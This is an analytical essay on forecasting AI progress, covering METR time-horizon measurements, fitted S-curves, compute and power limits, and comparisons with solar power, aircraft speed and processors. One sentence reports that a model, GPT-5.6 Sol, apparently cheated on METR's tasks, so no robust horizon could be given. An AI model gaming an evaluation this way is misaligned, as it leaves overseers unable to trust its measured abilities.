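The first five values predate a correction METR made in March 2026. METR had been using a statistical penalty that made its curves too shallow, and removing it lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

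Individual horizon estimates are rough, especially the longest ones. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. In one of METR's checks, a researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The perfect score on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

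Errors of this size matter less for estimating the trend than for measuring an individual model. The difference between 7 and 12 hours is about three-quarters of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at recent rates. But an error that large could hide the beginning of a slowdown.

METR's measure has nearly run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated in February. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and the 95 percent interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the rest.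 In June, METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because the model cheated, so the trend stops in May 2026.

### Why the data cannot show a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours today and has been doubling every four months. The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that have the same initial growth rate and pass through 12 hours today. One S-curve levels off at 1,000 hours and the other at 100 hours.

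| | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| One year ago | 90 minutes | 91 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Today | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| In one year | 96 hours | 89 hours | 52 hours |
| In two years | 768 hours | 437 hours | 90 hours |
| In three years | 6,144 hours | 861 hours | 99 hours |

The three histories differ by at most 13 percent, much less than METR's margin of error for any recent model. After another three years, the highest forecast is more than 60 times the lowest. One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves is that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

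Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results: an exponential, two that can grow faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The exponential reached a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in September 2028, and the two faster curves reached it in November 2027 and January 2028. The levelling curve almost never reached it.

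One of Moss's curves allowed for growth either slower or faster than exponential, and when fitted to the data it showed faster growth. These data therefore show no sign that progress had begun to slow by early 2026. That is a reason to reject claims that a slowdown is already visible, but it is only weak evidence against one that starts in 2028.

### The paper that predicted a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the curve

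h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. In the best fit, the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In the METR figures that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The ceiling of their curve must therefore have been close to 200 minutes.

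Models passed that level at about the time the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, though with an interval wide enough to include 200. The paper's data ended a month too early to include that estimate. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at more than three times the implied ceiling. Even METR's lowest adjusted estimates for that model, which exclude public tasks and allow for errors in task lengths, are a little over 300 minutes.

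Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps to explain the failure. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Under their method, a 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about 1,000 times as much as a 10 percent error on GPT-4. The last few models therefore determined almost the whole curve, and their horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line during 2025.

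The paper's second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for a slowdown. It treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies: the base language model, and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. In symbols,

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)),

where b and r are separate S-curves and r counts only for reasoning models. The fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models were levelling off and kept the overall trend going. Ge and colleagues also prove that multiplying several staggered S-curves gives growth that looks roughly exponential until the last one levels off.

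This model has six trend parameters for 15 data points, compared with two for METR's exponential. Its mean squared error is lower, at 204 compared with METR's 340, but extra parameters usually improve the fit to data already seen. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they fitted the models in different ways. The difference in fitting is a serious problem. When they replaced the two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, even though that version includes something very close to METR's trend as a special case and should fit at least as well if both used the same method. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

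The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. Both forecasts were too low even before that date. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, they would have reached a little over five hours by May 2026, when METR reported at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The change of tasks accounts for some of this roughly threefold difference, but probably not all of it. METR has not published a reliable horizon for any later model, so its results cannot show whether growth levelled off after July.

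Other evidence counts against the claim that base abilities have levelled off. *Think Fast*, a study that used data up to April 2026, measured the time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, estimates that OpenAI's newest model has probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because this test is also close to saturation. Training models to reason may also improve the answers they give without written reasoning.

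Only the paper's question about breakthroughs remains open. If progress consists of overlapping S-curves, exponential growth continues only while researchers keep finding new methods as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another such method is coming, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

### A reanalysis of the same data

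In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to examine whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead inferred this relationship from the data, using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together.

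They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An AI system that can do the 2-minute tasks can usually do the 30-minute ones, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did on all 12 measures they used.

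This does not undermine the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they are not challenging. The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly.

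The finding matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours, where the tasks end. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI systems continue to improve. A forecaster who expects the trend to bend could be right for a reason unrelated to compute or algorithms.

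### What could run short

The clearest limit is cost. If the cost of the largest training run grows 2.4x a year from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, it will reach $39 billion in 2030 and about $3 trillion in 2035. Around the end of 2032, it will pass the ceiling in Cotra's model, which is 1 percent of US output, now roughly $300 billion. A leading company's total research budget would pass that ceiling sooner, in about 2030, if final training runs continued to use only about a tenth of research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

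This limit is a reasonable basis for doubting that the trends will continue, because it has a mechanism and an approximate date. But at current rates, effective compute would still grow several hundred thousandfold between mid-2025 and early 2030. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a millionfold increase could not justify a date in the late 2040s with budget limits alone. One who thinks it needs a trillionfold increase could, because much of that growth would have to come after money became scarce.

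Chips and power could become scarce earlier, since supply is limited by the factories and power plants already built. Suppose that a training run uses 100 megawatts, that compute grows 4.5x a year, and that the work chips do per watt grows 1.4x a year. A run five years later would need about 34 gigawatts, the output of more than 30 large nuclear reactors. Longer runs and more efficient arithmetic would reduce this, but hardly by enough to make the power easy to supply. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth will slow because lead times are getting longer. Their argument holds even without an absolute shortage, as long as each larger step takes longer to build than the last.

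Data is harder to assess. In 2022, some XPT teams already expected a shortage. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that researchers keep inventing new ways to generate data, though nobody knows how long they can continue. The fact that progress continued through a past shortage is weak evidence about the next one, but it does mean doubters should explain why the usual remedies will stop working.

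The cost of running models could also slow progress. Chips that serve customers or run experiments are not available for training, and models that reason at length use more computation for each answer. METR's time horizon does not reflect the cost of running models, so it could keep rising even if the longest tasks became too expensive to automate. However, revenue from customers helps to pay for more chips, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025.

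A more specific argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, calculates that horizons now grow about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

If total compute grows 4.5x in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 10 percent, compute for reinforcement learning grows 45x. Another tenfold rise would bring the share to 100 percent, after which compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, likewise expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

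These forecasts are specific enough to be proven wrong, which makes them more useful than a general reminder that exponentials end. The results up to May 2026 do not refute them, because the predicted slowdown was not yet due. But if growth slowed back to 3x a year, it would still be exponential, and a 16-hour horizon would become a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) in a little over two years. Even with the predicted slowdown, the post gives a median of three years until AGI.

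### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress. In their model, compute contributes twice: companies use it to train models, and also to run the experiments that improve their methods. The time horizon is a function F of effective compute,

Y = F(A · C),

where Y is the horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency grows according to

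dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. With steady growth in compute, efficiency settles into growth at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If one halves, so does the other.

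They tested part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, growing about 2.8 times for each tenfold increase in compute. There were signs that the gains were smaller at the highest levels of compute, which would make the delays longer.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's September 2025 spending forecast, in which growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under that forecast, a one-month horizon at 50 percent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone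 originally due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2033 slips by five.

This is the best quantitative case for doubting that the trends will continue, because it starts from a stated cause and calculates the effect. But its starting point is out of date. In May 2026, METR measured Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80 percent success, at about three hours. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, that horizon would reach one month by autumn 2029. If the pace halved at the start of 2028, it would reach one month in the middle of 2031, less than two years later. Slower growth in compute would still delay the one-month milestone, as the model predicts, but progress since 2025 has moved the milestone closer to the period before the slowdown.

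The relationship between compute and horizons also does not explain the recent acceleration. If tenfold more effective compute gives only 2.8 times the horizon, effective compute would have to grow more than 500-fold a year for horizons to grow 17x a year. Either something else caused the extra progress since 2024, or the relationship has changed. The early expansion of reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, and if it was the cause, that would support the view that the faster pace is temporary.

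### Alexander's reply to the doubters

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but says this is no reason to expect it to happen by any particular date. He argues that someone who claims AI will never reach a worrying level should either explain what drives the trend and why it will stop, or admit ignorance and use a default rule. He expects a sceptic who offers an explanation to have calculated obvious factors, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and to say where existing models go wrong.

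Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, under which a process that nobody understands will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Most people date the era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old and should last about another seven. In the usual form of the rule, a trend that has lasted s years has a probability of s / (s + t) of lasting at least t more. The chance that this one ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, which is the figure Alexander gives.

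He is right that a confident forecast of an early plateau needs a mechanism, and the February paper shows what can happen when a forecast relies on a curve instead. But someone who spreads her probability over many dates doesn't need to name a mechanism. Even Lindy's law gives the trend only a 58 percent chance of lasting the five years that a millionfold rise would take, and a 25 percent chance of lasting until 2047.

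The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, and METR's data suggest that it changed around the start of 2024. The faster trend was therefore a little over two years old when he wrote, and Lindy's law gives about a 46 percent chance of another change within the next two years. The law does not predict whether that change would slow growth or speed it up. A forecaster could reasonably apply the seven-year record to the old pace and the two-year record to the new one, and so expect exponential growth to continue, but not necessarily at its present speed.

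### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this from their main model by assuming that only compute limits the discovery of better methods, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They say that their forecasts hold only until AI-driven research becomes strong enough to sustain progress without more compute, if that ever happens.

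An appendix to their paper adds researchers to the model and gives a way to test the idea. The input to research becomes E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is research labour and α is its importance relative to compute. Suppose that AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. Progress then keeps accelerating without any more compute only if

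α · λ/β > 1.

Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. The product is 0.64, so AI researchers would speed up progress but a shortage of chips would still slow it down. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a product above 1, and the calculation ignores the possibility that AI researchers get better as well as more numerous.

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is mixed so far. METR reported that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. We would expect this if AI had begun to speed up research, but more compute and better training methods could also explain it. The AI Futures Project found that AI had sped up research less by the end of 2025 than its scenario predicted. Companies tend to buy more chips while they automate research, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to any faster progress until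 the supply of chips grows more slowly.

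## How extrapolated trends fared in other technologies

Generalists often forecast by comparing a new case with similar past ones, so whether their caution about AI is sound depends on how similar trends turned out. There are examples on both sides. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* cites solar power, where forecasters guessed too low because they did not consider exponential growth. Doubters can cite aircraft, whose speed record has not risen since the 1960s.

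### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes solar projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Researchers at LUT University in Finland report in pv magazine that the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 projected total energy demand fairly accurately but greatly underestimated solar power. According to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, the IEA predicted solar growth of 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, but actual growth averaged 38 percent. Even Greenpeace's projections were too low.

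The table gives later projections in gigawatts (GW) of capacity. They come from the LUT researchers, DW, pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, RenewEconomy's *IEA misses the point on solar* and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

| Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 85 GW in total by 2017 | About 400 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
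| 2012 | At most 26 GW added a year, on average, for 23 years | 97 GW added in 2017 |
| 2022, most ambitious scenario | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | About 660 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025 | 540 to 650 GW added a year, on average, to 2035 | Not yet known |

The 2012 projection is almost a straight line, with yearly additions slightly below the 27.4 GW that the industry had installed in 2011. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey suggests that the IEA treated policy as the main cause of growth, so constant policy produced constant additions. The IEA's model may also have limited how much solar power a grid could absorb. These assumptions could explain the straight line, even though it looks like exponential growth bias.

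Koomey thinks this reasoning contradicts itself, because the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years to the 400 GW of 2017 would multiply capacity by six and cut costs roughly in half, which should raise sales. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats the IEA's position that none of its scenarios is a forecast. That is a fair defence of a single scenario, but it is weaker when so many scenarios err in the same direction.

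The IEA's analysts understood compound growth. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, they calculated that if yearly installations kept growing by 27 percent, they would rise from 97 GW in 2017 to more than 2,100 GW in 2030. They doubted that growth would continue at this rate because it would require more construction than the power industry had ever managed and far exceed governments' targets, and because more solar power would make daytime electricity less valuable.

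The next table compares the growth they doubted with SolarPower Europe's figures, as reported in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. The 2022 figure is calculated from the reported growth rate for 2023.

| Year | 27 percent growth a year from 2017 | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 320 GW | about 244 GW |
| 2023 | 407 GW | 452 GW |
| 2024 | 517 GW | 595 GW |
| 2025 | 656 GW | 664 GW |
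| 2026 | 834 GW | 612 GW (forecast) |

The extrapolation was almost exactly right for 2025, partly by luck, since it had been too high for 2022 and too low for 2023 and 2024. It then began to fail, and SolarPower Europe expects only 864 GW in 2030. In early 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 753 GW for 2026, but it has since cut that to 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026).

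China accounts for most of the decline. BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase had warned in pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025) that growth there could not continue at its past pace. pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames policy changes in a few large markets, not weaker fundamentals. The IEA's analysts had identified dependence on policy, especially China's, as solar power's weak point. They were right about the mechanism but about eight years too early, and yearly installations grew almost sevenfold in that time.

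Energy agencies have also overestimated solar power. In 1990, the US Energy Information Administration forecast solar's share of the country's electricity in 2010. The country reached that share four years late, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. Carbon Brief's *IEA four charts that show what a solar powered future looks like* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) once expected 147 GW of solar thermal power, which uses the sun's heat, by 2020. When the IEA later pushed that date back by seven to ten years, the world had 4 GW.

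### Trends that stopped

The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the rocket-powered X-15 reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967. Over that period, the record doubled about every nine years on average. No crewed, powered aeroplane has flown faster since. If the trend had continued until 2026, the record would be about 460,000 miles an hour, roughly 18 times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

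Airliners stopped getting faster because too few passengers would pay for the fuel, even though engineers could build faster aircraft. In the 1960s, the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but Air France and British Airways flew 14 Concordes between them.

Nuclear power also fell short of forecasts. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by the end of the century, but only about 100 were operating by then.

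Forecasts of rail traffic have also been too high. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106 percent, while road forecasts erred in both directions. Promoters often need a high forecast to win funding, so the rail figures are better evidence about the effect of incentives than about extrapolating exponentials. Incentives may also bias AI companies' forecasts of their own progress.

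Computer processors are an example closer to AI. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 740,000 cycles a second in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, then nearly stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to run several processors side by side. Forecasts that extrapolated clock speed past 2004 were badly wrong, but total computing power continued to rise.

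### Measuring how error grows

A few famous cases can support almost any conclusion, so systematic tests are more useful. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. A shock permanently changes the level from which later progress starts, so errors accumulate.

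To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years, multiply it by τ and add the result to today's value. The forecast can miss because new shocks occur or because the estimated average was wrong. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the expected squared error is proportional to

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged average. With five years of data, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five times that of a one-year forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale.

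Farmer and Lafond then tested the method on past data, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only the preceding five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, once they allowed for good and bad years tending to cluster. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant tendency to forecast too high or too low. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data.

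This is good evidence for extrapolation, but the study's choice of technologies favours it. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their full cost records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster with only the first half of those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The model also assumes that the average rate of progress never changes, although it did change for some technologies in the test data.

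Few of the 53 technologies resemble AI. Most are chemicals whose costs fell by less than 10 percent a year. Only transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved by more than 30 percent a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while AI training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year.

Suppose a forecaster has seven years of data on a fast trend that is as volatile as one of those five. With the correction for clustered shocks, the formula gives a roughly 75 to 90 percent chance that progress over the next five years will average at least half its past rate. The chance is about the same over ten years because the model does not include the possibility that a trend ends.

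### When costs depend on production

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, use a method that does allow progress to slow. It relies on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Their equation is

log cₜ − log cₜ₋₁ = −ω(log zₜ − log zₜ₋₁) + uₜ + ρuₜ₋₁,

where c is cost, z is cumulative production and ω measures how strongly costs respond to production. The last two terms are this year's shock and part of last year's.

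They estimate ω and the size of the shocks from past data, then choose a path for future production and simulate many possible series of shocks to get a range of costs. Suppose costs fall 20 percent each time production doubles. If production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11 percent a year, but if doubling takes ten years, they fall by about 2 percent a year.

In earlier tests on 50 technologies, the method's errors closely matched its stated uncertainty up to 20 years ahead. Way and colleagues compared the record of solar costs with 2,905 projections from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 percent a year, and every projection was below 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Compounded over the decade, the average projection implied a drop of about 23 percent, but the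 actual drop was about 80 percent.

Way and colleagues think an important cause of the overly pessimistic projections was the limits that modellers imposed, such as minimum costs for solar power. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums. *The future arrived early* (pv magazine, 2025) describes a review of 40 studies that again found projections too pessimistic. About half of the review's projections for 2050 already match today's prices, according to the article. As with the IEA's scenarios, the models compounded correctly, but modellers had built in doubt that the trend would continue.

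But Way and colleagues also stress that most technologies do not become steadily cheaper. After inflation, fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and the cost of carbon capture has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. The hydrogen and direct air capture forecasts in the XPT were wrong partly because costs and deployment did not follow the same trends as solar power.

Their tests also leave out the hardest part of the problem, forecasting production, because the forecasts of past costs used actual production. For AI, this would be like forecasting time horizons while already knowing how much compute companies would buy. Way and colleagues expect production to follow an S-curve but do not try to forecast when it will level off.

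### Damping a trend

Forecasters who expect growth to weaken, but don't know when, can use a damped trend. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the standard version in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). Their forecast h periods ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) · b,

where ℓ is the current level, b is the current growth per period and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. When φ is 0.9, growth is 10 percent smaller in each period than in the one before. When φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged.

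Damped trends have done well in the M-competitions, in which the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues compared forecasting methods on large collections of real data. In the fourth competition, which used 100,000 time series, the average percentage error was about 12.7% for the damped method and 13.8% for the same method without damping.

The formula can also damp exponential growth if ℓ and b are logarithms. The table shows the results for effective compute that is now growing 15x a year.

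| Damping factor per year | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years | Years to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 759,000x | 577 billion x | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 21,600x | 7.8 million x | 7.9 |
| 0.84 | 3,900x | 124,000x | 20.5 |
| 0.83 | 3,000x | 71,000x | never |

For example, with a factor of 0.9, the five terms in the brackets add up to 3.69, and 15^3.69 is about 21,600. If AGI needs a millionfold rise in effective compute, a factor of 0.84 gives almost the same wait as the superforecasters' median AGI date of 2047, but with a slightly smaller factor, effective compute never rises that much. In their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos suggest keeping the factor between 0.8 and 0.98, so a wide range of AGI dates is compatible with ordinary statistical practice.

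The forecasting competitions do not show which damping factor suits AI. Most of their series describe business, the economy or population, and the yearly forecasts went only six years ahead. The standard comparison also uses straight-line trends, damped and undamped. James Taylor found encouraging results for damped exponential trends in 2003, but he tested them on monthly series, few of which would have grown nearly as fast as AI compute.

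Gardner and McKenzie later gave a reason why damping works. If a trend could end in any period, φ can represent the chance that it survives each one. The damped forecast is then an average over futures where growth continues and futures where it has stopped, and may not resemble any of them. A forecaster who uses a φ of 0.84 may think there is about a one-in-six chance each year that growth stops, rather than expecting it to slow gradually.

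### When people damp trends by intuition

People also damp trends when they forecast without a formula, as Michael Lawrence and Spyros Makridakis found in 1989 when they asked people to forecast from graphs. One explanation is that people anchor on the last value. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested this in *Trend Damping* (2013) and found that people forecast more growth than the data implied when trends were shallow or already slowing, an error that anchoring cannot produce. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have adapted to the trends they usually meet, most of which weaken.

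Damping a trend is sensible when a forecaster knows only the numbers, but it will mislead her about an unusual trend. If she has rarely seen anything grow fifteenfold a year, she will damp it based on her experience with much slower growth. She should damp less when she knows what drives the growth and has reason to think it will continue, and she should adjust when reality keeps exceeding her forecasts. The IEA raised its starting point every year but, as Koomey notes, barely changed the shape of the projection that followed.

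Damping also has to apply to the growth rate rather than the yearly gain. Suppose effective compute stands at 1 after growing fifteenfold in the past year, so the last yearly gain was about 0.93. Applying a damping factor of 0.9 each year to that gain gives 4.4 after five years, whereas applying it to the logarithmic growth rate gives 21,600. A forecaster who damps the gain is treating exponential growth as linear, which is exponential growth bias, and the damping then lowers the forecast further.

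The amount of damping can also be a sign of bias. A factor of 0.84 preserves 84 percent of the growth exponent in the first year, while most of Wagenaar's participants accounted for only about 20 percent of it. The superforecasters' XPT forecasts of training cost fall between these cases. They expected growth to slow from 78 percent a year to 19 percent, which implies a yearly damping factor of about 0.74. That is more damping than the textbook range allows, though a forecaster who thought costs were already flat could justify it.

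### How long fast growth lasts

A forecaster who arrives at a random moment in a 30-year period of fast growth has a 25-in-30 chance of seeing at least five more years of it. This calculation turns past cases into a base rate, and the table applies it to several trends. The solar figures use Way and colleagues' estimate that solar energy supply grew by 44 percent a year for 30 years, and the last row is the trend OpenAI published in 2018.

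| Trend | Years of fast growth | Doublings | Chance of 5 more years | Chance of 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record, 1903 to 1967 | 64 | 7 | 92% | 84% |
| Transistors on a chip, since 1971 | at least 50 | about 25 | at least 90% | at least 80% |
| Processor clock speed, 1971 to 2004 | 33 | 12 | 85% | 70% |
| Solar energy supplied | at least 30 | 16 | at least 83% | at least 67% |
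| Compute in the largest AI training runs, 2012 to 2018 | 6 | about 20 | 17% | 0% |

The first four trends suggest that fast growth usually continues for another decade, but they are famous because they lasted, and nobody keeps a list of exponentials that ended after three years. The OpenAI trend, which comes from the same field as the disputed forecasts, suggests the opposite, although compute continued to grow at a slower rate after the trend failed. Alexander's rule, which is based on a trend's age, gives intermediate odds. Under it, a seven-year-old trend has a 58 percent chance of lasting five more years and a 41 percent chance of lasting ten.

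A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except its past growth could therefore defend a chance of roughly 60 to 85 percent that growth continues at roughly its present pace for another five years, and 40 to 75 percent that it does so for another ten. These ranges are judgements, and adding a few forgotten failures to the table would lower them. Growth at half the present pace is more likely, and would still be very fast compared with other technologies.

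The AI trend looks less secure when its length is measured in doublings instead of years. In a millionfold rise, effective compute would double about 20 times in about five years, more than solar energy did in 30. If growth ends when it exhausts money, electricity or customers, the number of doublings should matter more than the number of years. But much of the growth in effective compute comes from better chips and algorithms, which do not require proportionally more money. At 2.4x a year, the cost of the largest training run would double only about six times over the same five years.
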